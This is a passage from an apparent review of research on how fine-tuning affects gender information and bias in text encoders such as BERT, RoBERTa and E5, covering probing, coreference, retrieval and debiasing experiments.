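Zakizadeh and Pilehvar mention no such balancing, and their count of 396,347 biographies suggests that they used the full, unbalanced dataset. The drop they found still holds, because fine-tuning makes occupation easier to extract, which should have raised their gender scores. The direct traces of gender must have weakened enough to outweigh that effect. Without balancing, though, the remaining scores are hard to interpret, because an unknown part of them may reflect occupation.

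Another way to limit the problem is to train the gender probe on occupations outside the task. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) did this for models that classify medical occupations, using 3,000 biographies from five non-medical professions. Even after the models were trained with methods meant to promote fairness, the probe predicted gender with over 95% accuracy for all but one of them.

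### Harder to extract, but rarely gone

The effect of fine-tuning looks smaller when measured by probe accuracy than by compression. Probes on Orgad and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa still identified gender with 90.7% accuracy. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, accuracy on BERT's CLS vectors was 99.32% before fine-tuning and averaged 96.89% after it. Errors rose from about 7 to 31 per 1,000 biographies, so gender became harder to extract, but a linear classifier could still identify it in nearly every case.

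The same study fine-tuned BERT with a penalty for encoding gender. A second classifier was trained to predict gender from the CLS vector, while the encoder was trained to prevent it from succeeding. By the end, this classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but newly trained classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. Since gender remained so easy to recover despite the penalty, fine-tuning that simply doesn't reward encoding gender is unlikely to erase it.

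*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) split the final vectors of a RoBERTa model trained to predict occupations into 20 components. Some components mattered a great deal for predicting gender but comparatively little for predicting occupation. If training overwrote whatever the task didn't need, it should have removed these components.

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports a far larger loss. Fine-tuning BERT-base on the biographies lowered a nonlinear probe's F1 score for gender, which combines precision and recall, from 99.2 to 62.3 and made the online code 16 times as long. But the F1 score for occupation was 99.9, whereas fine-tuned models in the other studies were about 85% accurate. A near-perfect score suggests that something gave the answer away, such as a job title left in the text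 or an overlap between training and test data. A model that can pick out the job title has little use for the rest of the biography, so this result probably overstates the dilution in normal conditions. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* lists the same description lengths for the same two models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Balanced training data allows a more direct test of the idea that models lose gender information because it doesn't help with the task. If every occupation has equal numbers of women and men, gender no longer helps to predict occupation, so compression should fall further if the idea is right. Orgad and colleagues balanced the data in two ways. When they discarded surplus biographies of the more common gender, compression was 3.57, not significantly different from the 4.12 for the original data. When they repeated biographies of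 the less common gender, compression was 8.52, or about 117 bits per 1,000 labels, not far from the pretrained model's 99. Yet this model predicted occupations almost as accurately as the one trained on the original data (85.2% against 86.1%). A model can therefore learn the task well and keep most of its easily extracted gender information, even when that information doesn't help with the task. Repetition may encourage the model to memorise individual biographies, including their pronouns, but Orgad and colleagues didn't test this.

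### Other tasks and newer encoders

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks where gender matters less than it does for occupations. Five of their datasets consist of dialogue or related text, labeled with the gender of the person being discussed. For these, the task was to classify sentiment. Two others consist of tweets labeled with characteristics of the author. For one of these, PAN16, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user.

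| Dataset | Task | Probed attribute | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia | Sentiment | Gender of person discussed | 56.8 | 51.0 |
| Wizard | Sentiment | Gender of person discussed | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| ConvAI2 | Sentiment | Gender of person discussed | 80.3 | 72.8 |
| LIGHT | Sentiment | Gender of person discussed | 78.6 | 75.3 |
| OpenSub | Sentiment | Gender of person discussed | 72.3 | 70.2 |
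| DIAL | Sentiment | Author's race | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| PAN16 | Mention of a user | Author's gender | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| PAN16 | Mention of a user | Author's age | 57.7 | 59.0 |

Funpedia has three gender labels, so a chance score is about 33 for that dataset and 50 for the others. The code lengths rose for the five dialogue datasets and fell for the tweets, which is consistent with the F1 scores in every row.

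The dialogue results are evidence of dilution outside biographies, and they don't depend on the suspiciously high occupation score, although some of the drops are small. But fine-tuning on an unrelated task doesn't always cause dilution. Sentiment training made gender harder to extract from dialogue but race easier to extract from tweets, so the task alone can't explain the difference.

One possible reason is that texts about a person often state gender outright, with words such as "she", whereas an author's race, gender or age has to be inferred from style and topic. Fine-tuning can weaken information about a pronoun that doesn't affect sentiment, but a model learning to judge a tweet's tone may pick up stylistic features that also distinguish groups of authors. If this explanation is right, dilution should be most common for explicitly stated gender, as in biographies. Stereotype associations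 may behave differently. When Orgad and colleagues trained RoBERTa to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the stereotypical gender of occupations became easier to extract.

There is little evidence from newer encoders. Orgad and colleagues repeated their occupation experiments with DeBERTa, a 2020 successor to BERT and RoBERTa, and report similar trends, but they give correlations between measures and no compression scores. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar include JINA Embeddings in their chart of fine-tuned models but not in their written account of the experiment. Klein and colleagues studied a more recent Dutch BERT in 2026, but they followed gender through pretraining and did not fine-tune the model for a task. A full layer-by-layer replication on a recent encoder would be valuable, especially with a balanced probing set and in a language other than English.

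### Does the remaining bias sit in the classification head?

Fine-tuned models still make biased predictions, even though gender is harder to extract from their layers. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of this bias may originate in the classification head, and they recommend focusing debiasing there. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they measured neither the models' predictions nor the effect of changing the head.

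The inference is also logically limited, because the head's only input is the CLS vector, and it can't recognise male and female nurses at different rates unless their vectors differ. The head can affect how strongly that difference changes the predictions, but the difference has to come from the encoder.

The difference can be very small, however. Take equal numbers of female and male nurses, and guess "woman" whenever the classifier correctly labels someone a nurse and "man" whenever it doesn't. The accuracy of this crude gender test follows from the TPR gap:

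Accuracy = ½ × TPR (women) + ½ × (1 − TPR (men)) = ½ + ½ × TPR gap

A gender gap of 8 percentage points, roughly the average per occupation for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, requires gender to be predictable with only 54% accuracy. Probes reached 90.7% accuracy on Orgad and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Predictions can therefore be biased even after a large drop in compression, without the head having produced the bias by itself.

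Predictions became somewhat fairer when researchers trained the encoder along with the head. Orgad and colleagues found that the TPR gaps for all occupations added up to 3.09 with a frozen pretrained RoBERTa and 2.39 with a fine-tuned encoder. But occupation accuracy also rose, from 82.4% to 86.1%. That could explain the smaller gaps without any dilution of gender information, because a classifier that makes fewer errors has less room for unequal ones.

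*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* separated the two effects by deleting the gender direction from a fine-tuned BERT model, then retraining the head. Gender accuracy fell from 96.89% to 54.59%, while occupation accuracy stayed at about 85%. The root-mean-square TPR gap across occupations fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, so most of the bias didn't depend on the gender information that a linear probe detects across the whole dataset. That fits Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's suspicion that encoded gender is not the main problem, but it doesn't show that the bias is in the head. The vectors can still reflect differences within a single occupation, such as male nurses writing more about surgery, and a head trained on the original biographies can turn those differences into unequal predictions.

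## The case that fine-tuning strengthens gender associations

An occupation classifier mostly doesn't need gender information, but some other tasks depend on it. A system that has to work out whom "she" refers to does better if its vectors indicate which people in the text could be women, so training adjusts the encoder to encode this information. On this view, fine-tuning strengthens whichever gender cues the training objective rewards. When a text doesn't state someone's gender, the only available cue may be a stereotype, such as that nurses are women, and training can strengthen that too.

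This position can be true even if fine-tuning dilutes gender associations in occupation classifiers. If it is true, gender should become easier to extract after some kinds of training but not others.

### Learning to resolve pronouns

The clearest case is coreference resolution, the task of finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for it on OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus of about 625,000 sentences. Their system picks out stretches of text that might refer to something, builds a vector for each from RoBERTa's output, and predicts for each pair whether both refer to the same person or thing.

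In "Mary said she was tired", the link between "Mary" and "she" is easier to predict if both vectors encode a woman. In "The nurse said she was tired", the vector for "nurse" can match "she" in this way only if it associates nurses with women. The corpus may also add gender associations, since it contains more male than female pronouns and refers to men by their profession more often than it does women.

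Orgad and colleagues tested the models on WinoBias, a dataset of paired sentences about stereotyped occupations. One pair consists of "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" and the same sentence with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. The version with "he" fits the stereotype, which the dataset takes from US labour statistics. The version with "she" goes against it, so a biased system is more likely to choose the secretary. A system that relied only on meaning would do equally well on both versions. The fine-tuned models' F1 score was 6.6 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that went against it.

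To find out what had happened inside the encoder, the team masked the pronouns and probed the occupation words for their stereotypical gender. WinoBias has few occupations, so a probe could memorise that "secretary" counts as female. The team prevented this by ordering the data so that new occupations kept appearing during training, and by testing the probe on occupations it had not yet seen. To succeed, the probe had to use a feature shared by the vectors for "secretary" and "nurse" that also applied to, say, "librarian".

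The table includes models trained on a corpus augmented with copies of its examples in which female entities replace male ones.

| RoBERTa-base | Compression | Bits per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | 0.83 | 1,205 |
| Pretrained | 0.96 | 1,042 |
| Fine-tuned on coreference, augmented data | 1.50 | 667 |
| Fine-tuned on coreference, original data | 1.98 | 505 |

The probe did no better than guessing with the pretrained model. After fine-tuning, the labels took half as many bits to encode, as if the probe had given the correct gender a probability of about 70% each time. The spread across ten runs was only ±0.10.

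Pretrained RoBERTa's score of 0.96 means that a linear probe couldn't find a pattern that carried over from one set of occupations to another, but the model may still have encoded stereotypes. Fine-tuning may have created that pattern or made an existing one easier to find. The results with augmented data favour the second explanation, because about 70% of the saving in bits remained even though augmentation weakens the link between occupations and gender in the training text. Coreference training therefore probably amplifies associations from pretraining as well as teaching new ones, although augmentation may not have removed every link in the corpus.

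Stronger associations also go with more biased predictions. Across models trained on four versions of the data, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the F1 gap between the two kinds of sentence. In the occupation models, it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in either summary of the TPR gaps. The 82% figure is partly due to the experiment's design, because models trained on the two augmented versions had both lower compression and smaller gaps. The relationship is still what one would expect if the system used the stereotype to choose between the physician and the secretary.

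### Two differences at once

Compression roughly doubled after coreference training but fell by more than half after occupation training. The coreference experiment probed for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, while the occupation experiment probed for the gender of the person in a biography. The opposite results could therefore come from the task, the probed property or both. For example, both kinds of training might strengthen stereotypes while weakening information about pronouns. Separating these explanations would require probing both fine-tuned models for both properties.

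CEAT, the one measure shared by both experiments, tests whether career words lie closer to male names than family words do. Its effect size was 0.49 for pretrained RoBERTa, and it fell to 0.35 with coreference training and 0.22 with occupation training. So coreference training made the gender of occupations easier to extract while weakening a different stereotype. This evidence is weak because all three values are below the usual threshold for a medium effect and the word vectors came from Reddit comments, which have little to do with either task. But it counts against any claim that coreference training strengthens gender associations in general.

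### Encoders trained to retrieve documents

*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) allows a better comparison because it tests the same property in models with different training. It probed for the gender of the person in each Bias in Bios biography, the property that became harder to extract after occupation training. The models were retrievers, which encode questions and documents as vectors and return the documents that best match a question.

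They started from 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds and trained each with a contrastive objective, which pulls together the vectors of text chunks from the same document and pushes apart those from different documents. The training text was half Wikipedia and half other web pages. Nobody labelled it for gender, but two chunks of one woman's biography are both likely to contain "she", so encoding gender helps the model match them.

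Gender became easier to extract, with compression rising by 4 to 12 points, or 9% to 47% depending on the seed. A second set of biographies, from Wikipedia, gave consistent results. Since occupation training lowered compression on the same kind of text, the training objective clearly affects how easily gender can be extracted.

The rise is much smaller than it looks, because compression exaggerates differences between high scores. If the largest rise in points was also the largest in percentage terms, the score went from about 26 to 38. That saves about 12 bits per 1,000 labels, whereas occupation training had added about 144 bits for RoBERTa. The pretrained models already encoded gender so clearly that fine-tuning could improve the score only slightly in terms of bits saved.

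Contrastive training made occupation easier to extract as well as gender. Compression for occupation rose by 19% to 38%, and the ratio of gender compression to occupation compression fell. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to use gender as a shortcut when gender is much easier to extract than the feature it needs. By that standard, the retrievers were at slightly less risk than the BERT models they came from. A simpler reading is that training an encoder to represent whole passages makes many facts about them easier to extract, including the gender of the person described.

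The team also tested whether the retrievers used this information, comparing questions that specify a gender, such as "Who was the first female prime minister of Finland?", with neutral questions about people. They removed gender from the vectors by repeatedly training a linear gender classifier and deleting the directions it relied on. Compression for gender fell to 1.4. Retrieval scores dropped by 5 points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on the neutral ones, so the models had been using gender for the questions that specified it.

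But the gap between questions about women and questions about men remained. The team suggests that the gap came from the questions or the documents, for instance if articles about women were less informative. Training had strengthened gender information that the retrievers needed. Removing it made them less useful and did not make them fairer.

### Embedding models for recruitment

The most recent evidence comes from recruitment. In 2026, Yadav, of the staffing firm Randstad, published an audit of E5, a family of multilingual embedding models. It compares two ways of fine-tuning the same pretrained model, E5-Base:

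- Binary classification trains the model to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones.
- Knowledge distillation trains a model, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher.

Yadav encoded 99,000 biographies from Bias in Bios and calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each occupation. A lower value counts as more bias, because the model represents men and women in the same job less similarly. The audit also used StereoSet, which pairs a context with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. The StereoSet score is the context's average similarity to the stereotypical completion minus its average similarity to the anti-stereotypical one. An asterisk marks a score significantly different from zero.

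| E5-Base | Similarity of men's and women's biographies | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.776 | 0.0018 | −0.0017 |
| After binary classification | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 |
| After distillation | 0.599 | 0.0129* | 0.0132* |

Similarity fell in all 28 occupations after distillation. The small fall after binary classification was not significant (p = 0.218); a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. In an earlier analysis, Yadav treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, with up to 290 million pairs in one occupation, and found even a difference of 0.0046 highly significant. The published version compares the 28 occupations instead.

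The large fall after distillation may still have little to do with gender. Suppose that the similarity between men and women falls from 0.78 to 0.60, while the similarity between people of the same gender falls from 0.79 to 0.61. All the biographies have moved apart, but gender matters no more than before. A measure of gender separation has to compare the two similarities. If m is the average vector for men in an occupation and f the average for women, with every biography's vector scaled to length 1, then:

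Similarity of men and women = m · f

Separation = ½ (m · m + f · f) − m · f = ½ ‖m − f‖²

The separation is half the squared distance between the two averages. It is zero when the averages are the same, no matter how spread out the individual biographies are. Yadav reports only m · f, which depends heavily on the overall geometry of the space.

In many embedding models, all vectors point in broadly similar directions, which raises the similarity between every pair. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average vector or removing the few directions along which the vectors vary most. When Yadav applied these corrections, the difference between the distilled and pretrained models was unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav therefore doesn't treat the biography result as conclusive by itself and relies on StereoSet for support.

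StereoSet provides some support, but the distilled model's clearest result is in the profession category (p = 0.0004), which includes occupational stereotypes unrelated to gender. In the gender category, the binary model scored slightly higher than the distilled one. The binary model's score was not significant, but the category has only 255 examples, so the test could easily miss a real effect. A larger distilled model had a gender score of just 0.0025, which was also not significant. The audit ran 24 of these tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance. The profession result would survive a correction, but the distilled model's gender result, reported only as p < 0.05, may not. The tests also compare each score with zero rather than with the pretrained model's score.

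It is also unclear why distillation would have this effect. Yadav suggests that copying a teacher's full output preserves and concentrates subtle demographic patterns. But the teacher for E5-Base was the pretrained E5-Base itself, so the student began as a copy of its teacher. If the two processed texts in the same way, their outputs already matched, and something else in the set-up, such as how the training scaled the targets, must have moved the vectors.

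Earlier work on distillation points in the same direction. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) found distilled models less fair than their teachers, and *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student may amplify bias left in a partly debiased teacher. However, the main student in the 2022 study was a six-layer version of GPT-2, and its bias may have come from having less capacity than its teacher. That explanation doesn't apply to a student the same size as its teacher.

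De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025) test gender associations in a recruitment model more directly in *Unified Work Embeddings*. They trained MPNet, an encoder about the size of BERT-base, to place job titles close to the skills they require. The training data came from US job advertisements and text written by a language model. They used a version of WEAT for sentences to measure whether sentences about men lay closer to engineering job titles, and sentences about women closer to artistic ones. The effect size rose from 1.160 to 1.570, where the maximum is about 2. On the standard test with career and family words, it barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.392.

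The association grew for job titles, which the training covered, and not for general vocabulary. The two models calculate similarity differently, but that doesn't explain the rise, because a variant of the new model that used ordinary sentence vectors scored 1.508. But effect size is a difference divided by a spread, so it can rise because the male and female sentences moved apart or because the sentences within each group became more alike. De Lange and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and didn't test whether the increase was significant.

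### Tasks that give no reason to encode gender

If fine-tuning strengthens only the cues that a task rewards, gender should not become easier to extract after tasks that have no use for it. Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *SocioProbe*, tested six versions of RoBERTa-large, each fine-tuned on a different task:

- labelling parts of speech
- finding names
- judging whether sentences are grammatical
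- deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another
- answering questions
- classifying sentiment

The researchers probed every layer for the gender of a text's author, using product reviews and posts from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness site. For the product reviews, they also probed for the author's age.

The researchers expected some of these tasks to bring out information about a text's author, since earlier work had found that an author's age and gender can help with sentiment analysis. But the probes' scores stayed about the same or fell on every task. For posts by public figures, gender became harder to predict after training on logical inference and on sentiment. The losses were mostly in the last 5 to 10 of the model's 24 layers.

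The method could have detected an increase, because when Lauscher and colleagues used it to probe for grammaticality, the model fine-tuned to judge grammaticality scored clearly higher than the original from the fifth layer onwards.

These results rule out the idea that fine-tuning strengthens gender information whatever the task, but they fit the conditional claim well. They fit less well with Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' earlier experiments on tweets, where training BERT to detect mentions of other users made the author's gender easier to predict. If fine-tuning did this by bringing out features of style, Lauscher and colleagues should have found increases in gender information too, since their probes also had to predict gender largely from style and topic.

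The results provide less evidence about stereotypes. Recognising that a woman probably wrote a review is different from associating nurses with women, and none of the six tasks required the model to match a pronoun with an occupation.

### Training on gender-swapped text

A training objective can reward gender cues without strengthening stereotypes if the data doesn't support those stereotypes. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) continued training BERT on its original task, filling in missing words, using a small corpus called GAP. It contains 4,454 Wikipedia passages with ambiguous pronouns, balanced between men and women. The team swapped the gender of the people in the passages, including their first names, and trained the model for three passes over the data.

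They measured associations through the model's word predictions. In "My mother is a firefighter", they hid "mother" and recorded the probability that BERT gave to it. They then hid "firefighter" as well and recorded the probability again:

Association = ln [P("mother" with the occupation visible) / P("mother" with the occupation hidden)]

A positive value means mentioning the occupation makes the word more likely. The test used 60 occupations, chosen from US labour statistics, and 18 words for people in five sentence templates.

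| Occupations | Words for people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | Female | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mostly female | Male | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| Balanced | Female | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | Male | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly male | Female | −0.83 | 0.13 |
| Mostly male | Male | 0.16 | 0.21 |

For mostly female occupations, the difference between female and male words fell from 1.18 to 0.50 after fine-tuning. This means that seeing the occupation raised the odds of a female word over a male one by a factor of about 3.3 before fine-tuning and about 1.6 afterward. For mostly male occupations, the difference nearly disappeared, going from −0.99 to −0.08. Fine-tuning did strengthen one set of associations, those between women and jobs that men usually do, so it can strengthen associations that run against a stereotype.

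Almost all the change was in the words that had been least associated with an occupation, and the values for male words with male or balanced occupations hardly moved. Bartl and colleagues suggest that this is because male words have a more stable position in BERT, or because the swapped corpus contained slightly more female words than male ones. They didn't compare the result with a model trained on the original passages, which were already balanced, so the swapping may not have caused the change.

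The measure also failed in German. Female words had associations of about 2.1 and male words about 1.4, whether women or men usually did the job. German occupation words have gendered endings, so the test mostly measured grammatical agreement. Klein and colleagues later measured associations in Dutch using a gender direction instead of word probabilities, but word endings strongly affected their results too.

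Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, took the approach further in English. They collected news sentences that mention an occupation and a gendered pronoun, added a copy of each with the gender swapped, and trained BERT on both versions for 200 passes. They measured bias as the average absolute log₂ ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" across 60 occupations. For BERT-base, it fell from 1.27, which means one pronoun was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the other, to 0.08, which means the two were almost equally likely.

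This is a larger and more consistent shift than in the 2020 study, but the training sentences contained the same 60 occupations as the test. The model may have learned to treat those words neutrally without changing how it handles other words. Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to classify film reviews and found that BERT-base was still about 92% accurate. They didn't measure the bias again afterward, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning on a task brings the old associations back.

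## The case that fine-tuning hides gender bias without removing it

A classifier's predictions can become fairer while its encoder keeps the features that made them unfair. Testing only the predictions for fairness would then give false reassurance, because the bias could return as soon as someone trained a new classification head on the same encoder. Orgad and colleagues take up this idea from Gonen and Goldberg, who found in 2019 that several debiasing methods for older, fixed word vectors left most of the bias hidden in the vectors.

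A simplified example with invented figures shows how a head can hide bias. Suppose that women make up 90% of the nurses in the training data and 45% of everyone else, and that one number in the CLS vector gives the person's gender. A head that treats this number as separate evidence will shift the log odds of "nurse" by:

Woman: ln(0.90 / 0.45) ≈ 0.69

Man: ln(0.10 / 0.55) ≈ −1.70

If the rest of a biography makes "nurse" 73% likely, the head raises this to 84% for a woman and lowers it to 33% for a man. If the training data instead had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, both shifts would be ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, and the probability would stay at 73% for everyone. The encoder would still supply the same number for gender, but the head would have learned to give it no weight. Retraining the head on the original data would restore the shifts.

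This position mostly concerns fine-tuning on data that developers have altered to reduce bias. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the original biographies makes visibly biased predictions, even though gender is harder to extract from it than before fine-tuning.

### Retraining the head

Orgad and colleagues tested whether altered data changes the encoder or only the head:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on occupations, using either the original biographies or an altered version.
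2. They measured the compression of gender in the encoder and the bias in the predictions.
3. They froze the encoder and trained a new head on the original biographies.
4. They measured the bias in the predictions again.

The researchers either scrubbed the data or balanced the genders in each occupation by discarding surplus biographies (subsampling) or repeating scarce ones (oversampling). They trained ten encoders on each version of the data and ten new heads on each encoder. The table summarizes the TPR gaps in two ways, as a correlation and as a sum.

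| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation, first head | Correlation, new head | Sum, first head | Sum, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Before the team replaced the head, subsampling lowered the correlation by 0.44 compared with the original data. Afterwards, the correlation was only 0.07 lower, so about five sixths of the improvement disappeared. Measured by the sum of the gaps, about 40% of the improvement remained. Subsampling therefore changed the encoder, but far less than the predictions before the replacement suggested.

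Scrubbing barely changed the correlation at either stage, so the small move from 0.70 to 0.71 is weak evidence that it removed bias from the encoder. The sum is better evidence. With the first head it was 2.02, compared with 2.39 for the original data, and with the new head it was 1.99, so scrubbing produced a modest improvement that lasted. With oversampling, the sum started below that of the original data but ended above it, so the encoder was probably more biased than if the team had left the data alone. Occupation accuracy stayed between about 85% and 86% throughout, so differences in accuracy don't explain these results.

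Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression predicts how much bias returns, but their results show that it predicts the amount of bias after retraining rather than the increase. The sums with the new heads rise with compression, from 1.99 for the scrubbed encoders to 2.59 for the oversampled ones. The increase doesn't follow compression, since the correlation rose by 0.38 for the subsampled encoders and by only 0.08 for the oversampled ones, which had more than twice the compression.

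Even that pattern depends on the measure. After retraining, the gaps in false positive rates were largest for the subsampled encoders and second smallest for the oversampled ones. The subsampled encoders ended up with significantly smaller gaps in true positive rates than the original ones, although their compression was not significantly lower. They must have differed in some way that the gender probe didn't detect.

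### Training only the head

A control experiment gives the clearest evidence that a head can hide bias by itself. The team trained heads on a pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. Every head received the same vectors for a given biography, so any difference in fairness between heads must come from the heads themselves.

| Data for the head | Occupation accuracy | Correlation of TPR gaps | Sum of TPR gaps |
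|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 0.84 | 3.09 |
| Oversampled | 81.5% | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| Subsampled | 83.1% | 0.16 | 1.62 |
| Scrubbed | 80.7% | 0.81 | 3.15 |

Subsampling lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and roughly halved the sum without reducing accuracy. So a classifier can make much fairer predictions from vectors in which gender is very easy to find.

Oversampling also worked well with a frozen encoder, where its correlation was 0.44, but much less well with a fine-tuned one, where it was 0.73. This is probably because a fine-tuned encoder can memorise the repeated biographies. Once the model classifies those copies correctly, they contribute little to the training error and no longer push the head to treat women and men alike. A small head on a frozen encoder has less capacity to memorise, so the copies continue to affect training.

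Scrubbing did not reduce gender bias in a head trained on a frozen encoder. This fits the retraining test, in which scrubbing was the alteration whose effects lasted. Removing words from the biographies does not train the head to ignore the gender cues that remain, so scrubbing helps only if the encoder itself changes.

Many gender cues remain after scrubbing. A probe still identified gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. If the team also scrubbed the biographies used for probing, some of this drop, and some of the low compression, may reflect missing pronouns. To find the remaining cues, the team trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the words in the scrubbed biographies, deleted its most useful words and repeated the process. "Children" and "love" predicted women, while "software" and "sports" predicted men. Many such words reflect occupations dominated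 by one gender, so the team also looked at nurses alone. Among nurses, "midwife" and "faculty" predicted women, while "emergency" and "forces" predicted men.

These differences explain why subsampling makes predictions fairer than scrubbing does. In a subsampled dataset, half the nurses are men, so a general sign of being male is no longer evidence that someone isn't a nurse. Scrubbing removes some signs of gender but leaves the rest as informative about occupation as before.

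### Coreference models keep more of the improvement

In coreference resolution, altered data had a more lasting effect. Orgad and colleagues tried two alterations, separately and together. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the data with women in place of men, and anonymisation removes named entities such as people's names. The table gives the F1 gap between WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype and those that go against it.

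| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | F1 gap, first head | F1 gap, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |
| Anonymised and augmented | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 |

After retraining, a little under half of the improvement disappeared with augmentation alone, and about a quarter disappeared with both alterations. Most of the improvement therefore came from the encoder, which is consistent with the drop in compression. Augmentation adds examples, as oversampling does, but each added example shows a woman in a role that the original text gave to a man. The encoder can't fit these examples by memorising what it has already seen, which may be why it changes more.

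Orgad and colleagues also argue that anonymisation made the encoder more biased and that retraining revealed this, but their evidence is weak. Compression rose only from 1.98 to 2.07, and the anonymised model's F1 gap barely changed. The difference between the two models became statistically significant largely because the original model's gap shrank.

### Do probe scores predict biased predictions?

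If encoders can hide bias, a probe score should be a weaker guide to a classifier's current predictions than to those it would make with a head trained on biased data. The occupation models fit this pattern well. The table shows the share of variation in each bias measure that compression accounted for, across models trained on all four versions of the data. Two of the measures are new. Separation compares the predictions for each gender in an occupation with those for everyone in it. Sufficiency takes the people the model labels as, say, teachers and compares the true occupations of each gender with those of the whole group.

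| Measure of bias in predictions | First head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, correlation | 5% | 30% |
| TPR gaps, sum | 5% | 45% |
| False positive rate gaps, sum | 35% | 5% |
| Precision gaps, sum | 15% | 29% |
| Separation | 7% | 17% |
| Sufficiency | 20% | 57% |

Before retraining, the subsampled models weakened the relationship between compression and prediction bias because they made fair predictions while encoding a moderate amount of gender information. With new heads trained on the original data, their prediction bias matched their compression more closely. The exception is the false positive rate, for which the relationship nearly vanished.

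In coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the F1 gap with the first head and still accounted for 71% with the new one. Augmentation had changed the encoder as well as the predictions, so the two were already consistent before retraining. CEAT was much less informative. For occupations, it accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any measure. For the coreference F1 gap, it accounted for 25% with the first head and less than 1% with the new one.

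The relationship is weaker in other conditions. With DeBERTa, a later encoder, compression accounted for almost none of the variation in the sum of TPR gaps before retraining and 20% after it. When the team correlated RoBERTa's TPR gaps with the share of women in US labour statistics instead of the share in the training data, the resulting correlation no longer had any relationship with compression. All these figures also pool models trained on four different datasets, so they partly reflect differences between the datasets and may overstate how well compression would rank two encoders trained on the same one.

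Earlier studies mostly used association tests and found weaker relationships. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation overall. Their clearest positive result was for coreference with word2vec, a common type of fixed word vector, but it disappeared with fastText, which builds its vectors from pieces of words. In English hate speech detection, higher association scores went with larger gaps in recall when the researchers edited finished vectors, but with smaller gaps when they altered the text used to train the vectors.

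Part of the problem was that the two kinds of measure often concerned different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with association tests built from the words in the task data. Correlations with bias in coreference were now moderate to high, but those for hate speech remained weak or absent. Even in coreference, vectors with an association score of zero, which the test counts as unbiased, had an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

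In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared bias measures across 19 pretrained models, including models such as BERT and some that generate text. For gender, the correlations between CEAT and four measures of toxicity or sentiment in the models' output ranged from −0.12 to 0.21. When they rebuilt CEAT with toxic words to match the toxicity measures, its correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

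That result is weak evidence about fine-tuning because the models weren't fine-tuned before they generated the text. It also covers only 12 models, since the others weren't suited to generating text. The team did fine-tune the models for two other tasks, detecting toxic comments and hate speech, and there the correlations with the rebuilt CEAT were only 0.04 and 0.17. Matching the measures hardly helped on these tasks, although it helped greatly with text generation, which didn't involve the head or fine-tuning data. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning can change the predictions separately from the representations, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

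*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) made a similar comparison on Bias in Bios, using five fine-tuned language models. Some association tests correlated strongly with bias in the models' occupation predictions and others less strongly, but correlations based on only five models are unreliable.

### Debiased encoders that still encode gender

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a similar mismatch in encoders without a task head. They applied four debiasing methods to BERT and RoBERTa and compared the results on three bias benchmarks with the compression of gender in each layer. The two most relevant methods here are counterfactual augmentation and increased dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training. Developers can apply either method during pretraining or afterwards.

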